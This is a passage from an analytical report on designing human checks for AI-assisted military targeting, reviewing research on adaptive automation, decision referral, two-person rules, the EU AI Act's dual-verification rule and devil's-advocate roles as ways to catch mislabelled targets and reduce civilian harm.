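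For the truck, an easy check would pair the frame in which the software detected a tube with the clearest frame from another angle, and link to the original video in one click. For a building, it would pair the newest satellite image with the one used for the database label. With that comparison, an approver at Minab could have spotted the signs of a school within seconds. But someone else would have to obtain the newer image and align it beforehand, so the check shifts part of the work to them.

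Mistakes are easier to spot in the maze task than in targeting, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. Targeting software can outline a real bundle of poles and label it a launch tube, and nothing in the outline shows that the label is wrong. The outline also draws the eye to the evidence for the label, while evidence against it, such as the men unloading sacks, is not outlined. The display should therefore make the evidence against the label just as easy to reach. Even then, an enemy who builds decoys will try to make a quick check give the wrong answer.

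The payment result also matters to commanders. If they praise approvers for clearing the queue but never for catching errors, checking isn't worth the effort for approvers, however good the display is.

Friction and easier checking can also work together. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe forcing functions as another way of changing the time or effort involved in a decision, and an enforced wait can do this. An approver who can consent immediately saves half a minute by skipping the comparison images. If the consent button stays inactive for that half-minute and the images are already on the screen, looking at them takes no extra time.

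## Returning identification work to the operator at intervals

An approver who spends a shift checking labels never has to identify a vehicle unaided. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Approvers are in that position, and one remedy is to switch the labels off from time to time and let them identify objects themselves.

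Returning identification work to the operator at intervals is a form of adaptive automation, but most research on adaptive automation concerns the opposite shift, in which the machine takes over work because the person has too much. The direction matters for weapons because shifting work to the machine leaves the approver with less to judge.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested returning work to the operator in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while automation handled the engine-status task and sometimes failed. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed it back. In another group, only participants who had been missing too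 many failures took over, and the control groups never did.

In the first 40 minutes with the automation, every group was unlikely to catch a failure. Both groups that then had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more failures afterwards. This is the best evidence for the measure, because the researchers counted the machine failures that people noticed, and an approver has to notice machine failures too. But they followed participants for only 40 minutes after the manual control, so the benefit might not last through a long shift. An engine fault is also probably easier to recognise than a bundle of poles that looks like a launch tube.

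A targeting unit could copy the schedule. After 40 minutes of ordinary approvals, the display would hide all labels, boxes and scores for ten minutes, and the approver would identify every vehicle from the raw video. At two minutes a file, five files would go through a judgment-first workflow, and the approver might then be more alert on the rest. The software would keep running in the background, so staff could compare its answers with the approver's and gradually learn how accurate the approver is without help.

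The software should still collect and display the evidence during these ten minutes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Their accuracy fell sharply when the software recommended wrongly, whether it ranked every option, offered the top three or gave only the best one. Accuracy did not fall this way when the software only listed the options with facts such as distances. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time.

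### What can trigger a switch

The 1996 experiment used two triggers, a fixed time and poor performance. Designers have proposed several others.

| Trigger | Measurement | Possible switch | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Time since the last manual spell | Labels go off for ten minutes | The spell starts just as an attack does |
| Event | Something outside, such as a drone reaching a town | Labels go off over the town | Nobody foresaw the event that mattered |
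| Falling performance | Missed seeded errors or slow reactions | Labels go off for that approver | The evidence arrives after the mistakes |
| Estimated workload | Number and difficulty of objects waiting | Software takes the easy objects | The approver loses work during a surge |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, pupils or brain activity | Software takes over a task | Hard work that is going well looks like overload |

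De Greef and Arciszewski give an example of an event trigger in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*. A warship's crew must identify any approaching aircraft or vessel before it comes within a set range, and the system steps in if they haven't. This trigger is easy to understand and test, but as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out, such triggers don't depend on how the operator is doing.

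Performance triggers do take account of it, but performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, according to the same 2007 paper. Seeded errors would be slower still. If one file in fifty contains a seeded error, an approver who handles a hundred files a shift sees two and could miss both by chance.

Physiological signals arrive faster but are hard to interpret. De Greef and Arciszewski note that the body responds to workload with a delay, and that signs of strain may come from someone who is coping by trying harder. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn found that people's pupils were about the same size in heavy traffic whether they worked manually or with automation, perhaps because the pupils could not widen any further. In an earlier paper, de Greef and Arciszewski wrote that systems driven by brain activity still had critical problems to overcome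 before they could be used outside the laboratory.

Designers of a workload trigger must also choose the right task for it to hand over. Taylor (2013) argues in *What to Automate* that designers should consider which mental resources a task burdens. An approver with too much video to watch gains little if software takes over the radio log.

### Following the operator's eyes

An eye tracker can measure attention more directly. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) put 25 students, most of them in officer training or other military programmes, in command of a simulated convoy and three drones. If a student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message or a flashing box. No tasks moved between the student and the machine, so this is a cue rather than adaptive automation in the strict sense.

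Each student did one session with the cues and one without. The researchers scored them on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes they reported. Scores were significantly better with the cues, but the gain appeared only among students who had the session without cues first. Students who had the cues first did about equally well in both sessions.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues worked. When students had the cues in their second session, practice and cues would both favour that session. When they had the cues first, the two effects would favour different sessions and might cancel out. The cues may therefore have helped about as much as one practice session did. Alternatively, as Jei and colleagues suggest, the cues may help only people who already know the system. The cues did not significantly change how quickly students made their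 first decision after an interruption.

A targeting display could use the same tracker to check whether an approver had looked at the men unloading sacks from the truck. But a glance would pass this check even if the approver had not understood what the men were doing. A person or a program must also select the important parts of the picture beforehand, and a program's selection would be another machine recommendation. Calibration can also fail, as it did for two of the 25 students, whose cued sessions the researchers had to drop.

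### The Dutch naval experiments

De Greef and Arciszewski worked on ships' command centres, where operators identify each contact on the display, called a track, as friendly, neutral or hostile. In their system, the operator and the machine both identify every track, and the system stores their answers separately. At the lowest level of automation, the operator can look up the machine's answer. At the second level, the machine points out disagreements. At the third, it acts on its own answers but notifies the operator, who can intervene. At the highest level, it takes over the task entirely.

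The first experiment tested whether the number and difficulty of tracks predict workload. Eighteen students handled scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way, and their workload ratings rose with each step. The second experiment used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios, and during them the participants left more tracks waiting for a first identification and took longer to respond to the machine's signals.

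Yet they rated their workload the same in both. One participant admitted that his rating "should have been five", the maximum, for much of the time, because he had not identified everything. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere. A trigger based on these ratings would not have fired.

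The problem would be harder to see in a strike queue than on a ship's display. An unidentified track stays on the display as pending, but an approver can skip a check and still approve the file, and the queue doesn't show that the check is missing.

The naval system's second performance measure treated a growing number of disagreements between person and machine as a sign that the person was falling behind. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that some disagreement is inevitable, and on a ship it often does mean that the operator has missed new information. But the measure would be dangerous in an approval procedure, because an approver who catches many of the software's mistakes also disagrees with it often. The system could then hand that approver's work to the software because the approver was doing well. A targeting unit should measure performance on cases with known answers and should not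 count agreement with the machine.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a trial of the Dutch approach with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. Adaptive automation had an efficiency effect of 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. This is a large gain for an overloaded crew, but it does not show that the officers caught more of the machine's wrong identifications.

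### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, also tested handing identification work to the machine. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions in which they supervised a drone and a ground vehicle, answered radio calls, and watched a map on which a symbol sometimes moved. In some missions, they identified the drone's targets throughout. In others, recognition software took over halfway through. In a third kind, the adaptive missions, the software took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the symbol movements so far.

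| After the halfway point | No software | Software always takes over | Software takes over if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Workload rating for the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive version did about a third better than the fixed one. But people did so poorly on the map that the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Participants therefore received almost the same help, at the same moment, in both kinds of mission. Adjusting the help to the person can hardly explain the 15-point gap, so the experiment is weak evidence for the trigger.

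The comparison with no software is more convincing. Handing identification to the software freed people to watch the map, and they noticed about twice as many changes. But identification is the task an approver most needs to keep. The researchers measured awareness of the map, not whether people caught targets that the software had misidentified.

### Referring selected objects to a person

Software can also choose which objects a person should identify. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) tested this with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed and altitude, and followed a decision tree to label each one hostile or non-hostile. They did not see the software's answer. The software labelled every object it did not refer to them.

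The first experiment measured how accuracy changed when people had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to identify in two minutes. A person who followed the decision tree correctly would recognise 87 percent of hostile objects and wrongly call 4.6 percent of harmless ones hostile. Each object took about 12 seconds, so people could finish about ten. The system labelled unfinished objects at random, and accuracy fell at higher loads largely as random labelling would predict. The researchers excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55 percent of the objects, so the results describe only people who could roughly keep up with the task.

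The referral policy compares the expected cost of letting the software decide with the expected cost of asking the person. The researchers assigned a cost of 8 to calling a harmless object hostile and 12 to missing a hostile one. If the software puts the probability that an object is hostile at *p*, its expected cost is the smaller of

8 × (1 − p) and 12 × p

and the person's expected cost is

8 × (1 − p) × F + 12 × p × M

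where *F* is the share of harmless objects the person calls hostile and *M* is the share of hostile objects the person misses. Both depend on how many objects the person has. The software refers the objects for which the person would save the most.

In the second experiment, 14 people worked under this policy and under one that referred seven random objects from each batch of 30. Choosing which objects to refer produced significantly lower costs. But random referral is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show how either policy compares with a person judging all 30.

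Such a policy would miss the truck behind the market, which scored 0.91. If that score is a true probability, the software's expected loss is 0.72. For a person who follows the tree correctly, *F* is 0.046 and *M* is 0.13, so the expected loss is 1.45. The software would therefore keep the truck and classify it as hostile. The policy works well for objects with uncertain classifications, but it never sends the software's high-confidence mistakes to a person.

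Whether a case is worth referring also depends on how the policy weighs the two kinds of error. With these figures, the truck would be worth referring if calling a harmless object hostile were at least 1.4 times as bad as missing a hostile one. The experiment treated it as only two-thirds as bad, which may suit air defence but not a strike that can wait. Even with better weights, a unit that requires human consent for every strike can use the policy only to decide which files to examine longest.

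### When many targets arrive at once

A workload trigger shifts decisions to the machine during a surge, which is also when wrong approvals may be most likely. Hurried people have less time to check and may rely more on the software, as the pathology experts did under a ten-second limit. The alternative is to slow the flow of files, so that a new one reaches the approver only when they have time to judge it.

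Suppose 300 objects appear within 20 minutes, half of them hostile and half harmless. In that time, one person can judge 100 of them, chosen at random. The person is as accurate as Kaza and colleagues' decision tree allows. The software is as accurate as theirs, which recognised 81 percent of hostile objects and wrongly classified 18 percent of harmless ones as hostile.

| Rule | Hostile objects recognised, of 150 | Harmless objects called hostile, of 150 | Time |
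|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides the other 200 | 125 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| The other 200 wait for the person | 131 | 7 | 60 minutes |
| Nobody acts on the other 200 | 44 | 2 | 20 minutes |

Waiting for the person gives the best answers but takes three times as long, and the calculation assumes that the person does not tire. Letting the software decide is fast but nearly triples the number of harmless objects called hostile. The result is the same if an approver accepts every software label for the other 200 objects, but the log then records all 300 decisions as human.

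For buildings and parked vehicles, the unit should send target files to operators more slowly and never count a file as approved if nobody has judged it. Waiting for an operator to judge an incoming missile may get the crew killed, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo accept that a system may make specific protective responses without the crew's permission. The unit should decide in advance which cases allow this, because every target can seem urgent during a surge.

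Sending the operator a steady flow of objects need not waste much of their time. In simulations by Kaza and colleagues, referring a fixed number of well-chosen objects from each batch worked almost as well as letting the number vary. The software handled any objects beyond that number, but in a strike procedure those objects would have to wait for the operator, and the length of the wait would depend on staffing.

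The workload trigger can still be useful in reverse. When the queue is short, the software can hide its labels and return identification to the approver, who then has time to do it. De Greef and Arciszewski warn that too little work also harms attention, so quiet hours are a good time for manual identification. But approvers who do it only then get no practice at identifying objects under pressure, so training has to provide it.

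### Knowing who holds the task

Each switch between software labels and manual identification can cause confusion. Suppose the display normally marks clinics in blue. During a manual period the blue marks disappear, and an approver who has forgotten the switch may conclude that there is no clinic nearby. To prevent this error of omission, the display should mark each object "not assessed by software" while the labels are off.

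*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of different ways to switch tasks between software and 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four ten-minute runs with four tasks: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving circle and managing fuel. In some runs, the software took over and returned tasks by itself. In others, it suggested each switch and the aviator decided. Some runs also had a panel that showed the software's workload estimate and thresholds.

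The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions, including which tasks had been automated. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | Software switches | Aviator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, no panel | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Understanding of the situation, with panel | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness of current readings and lights, no panel | 0.62 | 0.51 |
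| Awareness of current readings and lights, with panel | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the switches, but on average they were less aware of the current readings, possibly because deciding took attention. The panel increased their workload, so a short "labels off" notice is probably better for an approver than a running account of why the software switched.

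Leaving the choice entirely to approvers would defeat the purpose, because those who habitually over-rely on the software could decline every manual period. A compromise is to make the period compulsory but let the approver choose when to start it within, say, a fifteen-minute window. The switch should come between files, because an approver who loses the labels halfway through a file will still remember them. Vogl and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which forced takeovers by automation reduced awareness and slowed responses.

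## Requiring a second person to check the target

Some two-person rules are meant to stop one person from doing something unauthorised, and others to catch mistakes. A rule that makes sabotage very hard may still let most mistakes through, so a unit has to know which problem its check is meant to solve.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The best-known rule of this kind protects American nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone is with a weapon, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a missile, two officers have to operate separate controls at the same time, and the layout prevents one person from working both sets.

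A rogue officer would therefore need an accomplice to launch. But the officers check only that the launch order is genuine, and they do not assess the target. If a president ordered an attack because of a false radar warning, both officers could follow every step correctly and still launch.

An approval screen with two consent buttons copies this design. It would stop a lone approver from misusing a weapon and would log both approvers' names. But if the software has mislabelled a market trader's truck as a rocket launcher, two honest approvers may both accept the error. The second person can catch it only if they have examined the truck and feel free to disagree.

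### How often two people miss the same error

Suppose each of two people misses 10 percent of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same one only 1 percent of the time. For two equally accurate people, the general formula for the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the share that each person misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same errors. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. The second person then removes a little under half of the missed errors, when independence would have removed nine-tenths. Put another way, once the first person has missed an error, the second misses it too 55 percent of the time.

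Some correlation between the two people's errors is unavoidable, because a bundle of poles that looks like a launch tube will fool most people who see it from that angle. The approval procedure can add more, because two people at the same screen tend to look at the same things. Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, measured where two pilots looked before and after they engaged the autopilot. Afterward, the pilot flying the aircraft spent much less time on the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, and more on the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction, and so did not make up for what the flying pilot had stopped watching.

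A shared recommendation has a similar effect, since one red box draws both people's attention to the same vehicle and suggests the same answer. Rank can also discourage a checker from disagreeing. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation of a drug. A lieutenant may likewise hesitate to question a major who has called the target a launcher. Even between equals, a checker who knows the first answer tends to repeat it, as Dror argued about forensic laboratories.

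At Minab, two people who started from the same database entry would probably both have written "military", even if they had worked in separate rooms. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that standard, a second person who rereads the same file has checked very little. One approver could instead start from the drone video and the other from the newest satellite image.

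### Crews and reduced effort

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simple flight simulation. A program announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told participants which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so checking them would have exposed every error. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other watched the same screen while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

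On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, so pairs may have had a small advantage that the test could not detect. A large advantage is unlikely. If the co-pilots had caught wrong instructions as often as the average participant, and independently of the pilots, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the six. The test would very probably have detected a difference that large.

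Training about automation bias did help. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those given ordinary instructions. Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display significantly reduced these errors. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed.

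Skitka's pairs may have failed because both members missed the same errors or because each tried less hard. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, and one of their tasks was to check automated diagnoses against the raw readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

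On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If both partners had checked as often as the solo participants and their lapses were independent, they would have covered about 137. The solo participants also checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less, so the loss could grow over a full shift. The automation never failed in this experiment, so these figures measure how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

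*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and teams then did better than individuals. A targeting unit can easily do the same by logging each approver's answer separately and scoring each approver on cases with known answers.

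Reduced effort raises *p*, the share of errors that each person misses, and can cancel the benefit of a second person. With a correlation of 0.5, two people who each miss 17 percent of errors jointly miss about 10 percent, so they do no better than one careful person who misses 10 percent. Larger groups may do worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who writes on nuclear security, in which each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15 percent. In that calculation, crews of two or three remain more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable. A headquarters that adds a third or fourth signature after every mistake could therefore end up with more mistakes.

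### Double-checking medication

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk drugs. The nurses can compare the syringe with a written prescription, but weapon operators have no such record of what is under a truck's cover. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to how people behave under a two-person rule than to how many mislabelled targets they would catch.

The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications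 with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that the difference was large enough to matter to patients.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, reported a larger effect. They assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to double-check or single-check drugs in a simulation with planted errors. Of the 21 double-checking pairs, 7 caught the errors and 14 missed them, while 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs caught them.

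Nurses also often double-check without working independently. At a children's hospital in Sydney, the rules required two nurses to check most drugs without telling each other what to expect. Observers watched 3,563 doses covered by this rule. The nurses checked 36 of them fully independently, and for another 3,296, one nurse gave the other a detail such as the drug's name. Both kinds of check would have looked the same in a log of signatures, which would have shown nurses following the rule for more than 90% of doses. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The study did not randomly assign nurses to double-check, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

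Enforcing independence seems to help. In simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, nurses caught 77.7 percent of planted errors when two checked separately and 66.3 percent when one checked alone. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 89 percent. From this result, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5, although some of the shortfall may come from reduced effort.

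The benefit of a second checker depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years of practice caught 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent with a second checker. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0 percent alone and 67.0 percent with a second checker, a difference small enough to be chance. If the decline is real, correlated misses cannot explain it, because two nurses who missed exactly the same errors would still do no worse together than one of them alone. The less experienced nurses must then have tried less hard in pairs, which fits the finding that they caught more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Two new approvers may therefore be a poor substitute for one experienced approver.

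Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double checks. Common reasons were interruptions, a heavy workload and having no second nurse available. A targeting cell would face the same problems during a surge, when it most needs the check.

### Who sees the recommendation

A unit can show the recommendation to both people from the start, to only one of them, or to neither until both have recorded an answer. To see how much the choice could matter, consider a hypothetical queue of 100 nominations, 80 military and 20 civilian. Suppose people who see the recommendation first accept 95 percent of correct recommendations and 60 percent of wrong ones. People who judge first answer "military" for 75 percent of the military objects and 25 percent of the civilian ones, and they keep those answers after seeing the recommendation. The correlation between the two people's answers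 is 0.5 when both see the recommendation first and 0.25 otherwise. The force strikes only if both people answer "military".

| Arrangement | Military objects struck, of 80 | Civilian objects struck, of 20 | Split decisions | Assessments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, sees the recommendation | 76 | 12 | – | 100 |
| One person, judges first | 60 | 5 | – | 100 |
| Two people, both see it | 74 | 10 | 9 | 200 |
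| Two people, only one sees it | 59 | 4 | 27 | 200 |
| Two people, neither sees it at first | 49 | 2 | 28 | 200 |

Adding a second person who sees the same recommendation doubles the work and spares only two more civilian objects. One person who judges first spares more with half the staff, but only because this example assumes that judging first has a large effect. If judging first lowered the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60 percent to 48 percent, one person doing it would strike as many civilian objects as two people who both see the recommendation. The experiments on medical images found smaller effects than that, so a unit should measure its own rates before relying on this comparison.

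Hiding the recommendation from both people protects civilians best, but the force passes over 31 of the 80 military objects. As a compromise, one person can see the recommendation and look closely at whatever the software has found, while the other judges the target without seeing it. This works only if the two do not talk before both have answered, which is difficult in a small control room. Separate rooms or headsets would help, and the software should lock both entries before either person can see the other's.

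When the two people disagree, someone has to settle the decision. The more senior of the two should not do it, because the check would then become one person's decision. If the strike can wait, the unit can use the same default as for disagreements with the software, which is to hold the strike and look again when a sensor is free. If the unit needs an answer without new evidence, a third person can assess the file without seeing either earlier answer. In the arrangement where neither person sees the recommendation at first, a third person as accurate as the other two would raise the totals to about 66 military and 4 civilian objects. Both totals are better than when one person judges first, but this arrangement takes 228 assessments instead of 100. The estimate is also optimistic, because objects that two people disagree about are usually harder to judge than average.

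A unit can save staff time by sending the second person only the targets that the first has approved. When the first person judges before seeing the recommendation, the second then assesses 65 files instead of 100. But the second person knows that the first approved every file they receive. Mixing in 20 of the rejected files would partly hide the first person's answers and still save 15 assessments. The rejected files would stay rejected, whatever the second person said.

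All these arrangements need a second person who is qualified and available. If only one person on the night shift can read radar imagery, a second signature from someone who can't adds nothing. The unit would do better to postpone strikes that can wait until another analyst comes on duty. A unit facing an incoming missile may have to rely on one person's judgment.

### The European rule for biometric identification

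The European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, cites the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

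The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could exempt many of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Lawmakers originally set the date for August 2026 but postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late.

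Even then, the rule will not bind a targeting unit, because Article 2 of the Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the exclusion by referring to public international law and the special character of European defence policy.

A force could still adopt the rule voluntarily, but it would need to tighten the wording. The word "separately" suggests that two people should not just agree aloud at one screen, but Article 14 lets both see the machine's match before they look at the face. A military version should require each person to record an assessment before seeing either the match or the other person's answer. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. That provision is worth copying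 unchanged, because teaching people about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed in Skitka's experiment, while adding a second person did not.

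## Appointing someone to argue against the strike

A second person who examines a target may make the same mistake as the first, and then nobody objects. A unit can guarantee an objection by creating a mandated dissent role, whose holder must argue against the proposed strike whatever they think of the target. The older name is "devil's advocate", from the Catholic Church's practice of having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. Armed forces usually use the term "red team".

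### The dissenter's task

For the truck behind the market, which the software labels a launcher, the dissenter should receive the raw video, the satellite image and the map at the same time as the approver. The dissenter should also commit to an assessment before seeing the label. Someone who joins only after the commander has chosen a weapon has to object in front of people who want to finish.

Once the label appears, the dissenter has perhaps five minutes to write down:

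- another identity for the object that fits the video, such as a trader's truck carrying poles for stalls
- the evidence that would settle which identity is right, and who could get it, such as a drone pass from a lower angle
- any reason to expect civilians nearby, such as the market's opening hours

A person who must always object will object to good targets as well as bad ones, so the approver can't distinguish them from the objection alone. The form therefore needs a last line where the dissenter steps out of the role and states whether they found verifiable evidence against the label. Suppose the software nominates 100 objects, 80 military and 20 civilian, and dissenters find such evidence for 12 of the civilian objects and 8 of the military ones. Holding those 20 strikes lowers the civilian share of the targets from 20 percent to 10 percent (8 of the remaining 80), but it also delays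 8 lawful strikes.

The dissenter should be able to delay a strike but not veto it. A veto would make the dissenter a second approver. Commanders would then blame the dissenter for every target that escaped, and the dissenter would soon object less. The delay could last until someone obtains the missing evidence or a fixed time runs out, say 30 minutes for a parked truck. After that the approver may go ahead, but must answer the objection in writing. If the truck is about to drive off, even a short delay can amount to a veto, so the unit has to decide beforehand which strikes the role covers.

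The commander whose strikes the dissenter delays should not write the dissenter's evaluation. An officer outside the strike cell could instead test dissenters on old cases with known answers and score how often their evidence pointed to a real error. Scoring them by the number of strikes they stopped would reward people who claim to find evidence against every strike.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

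A 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research also found that groups did better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a counterproposal, than with expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. This comparison is relevant because a targeting recommendation resembles expert advice that nobody has contested. But most of this research concerns planning and business decisions, and it does not show how many mislabelled targets a dissenter would catch.

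Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an assigned dissenter works as well as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options rose in steps of $75,000 to more than $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each participant received scripted messages. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

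Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position than the sincere-dissent group did. Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate led people to convince themselves they had been right all along. However, her account compares thoughts in favour of people's own position only between these two groups, so it does not establish that a devil's advocate makes people more one-sided than having no dissenter.

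In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes the argument. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same objections in every group. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown to the group, known to oppose the script, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy. Results for those three kinds did not differ from one another, so being asked to play the role removed the benefit of dissent even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the argument.

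These results do not contradict Schwenk's, because an assigned critic may be better than none and still worse than a colleague who really disagrees. Neither of Nemeth's experiments used a question with a right answer, so they measured how people thought rather than whether they were correct.

### How an objection can strengthen the first answer

According to Nemeth, people treat a role-player differently because they know that no argument will change the role-player's position. In the truck case, the dissenter might suggest that the shape is market poles. An analyst might reply that it is too straight, and the dissenter, having done the job, would drop the objection. The team would then have one more argument for "launcher" and a record that somebody challenged the label. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, adds that devil's advocates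 often don't press hard because they gain little by doing so.

The best remedy is to look for sincere disagreement before assigning someone to disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. A judgment-first workflow reveals such disagreement, because the locked entries show who wrote "goods truck" before hearing anyone else. The unit should ask that person to explain the entry but should not appoint them as the dissenter, since in Nemeth's second experiment the appointment itself caused the harm. It should appoint a dissenter only when everyone agrees on the target.

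Rotating the role may also help, because colleagues learn to discount a person who objects every day, and that person may worry about promotion. Nemeth's experiments did not test rotation. Newcomers argue less well, so the role should probably rotate within a small trained group.

Giving the dissenter evidence that the others lack is more promising. The dissenters in Nemeth's experiments had only arguments, which a group can dismiss as role-playing. A dissenter with access to aid agencies' vehicle records or a line to a regional analyst can report facts that hold whether or not the dissenter is sincere, such as that a licence plate belongs to a vegetable trader. The book extract similarly recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge rather than appointing artificial dissenters. Neither source tested this in target assessment.

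Requiring the appointed person to offer another identity for the object makes the role more like dialectical inquiry, which may save time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, using 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce a plan, but their plans rested on better assumptions. That improvement justifies the extra time when a strike can wait.

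### Israel's review office

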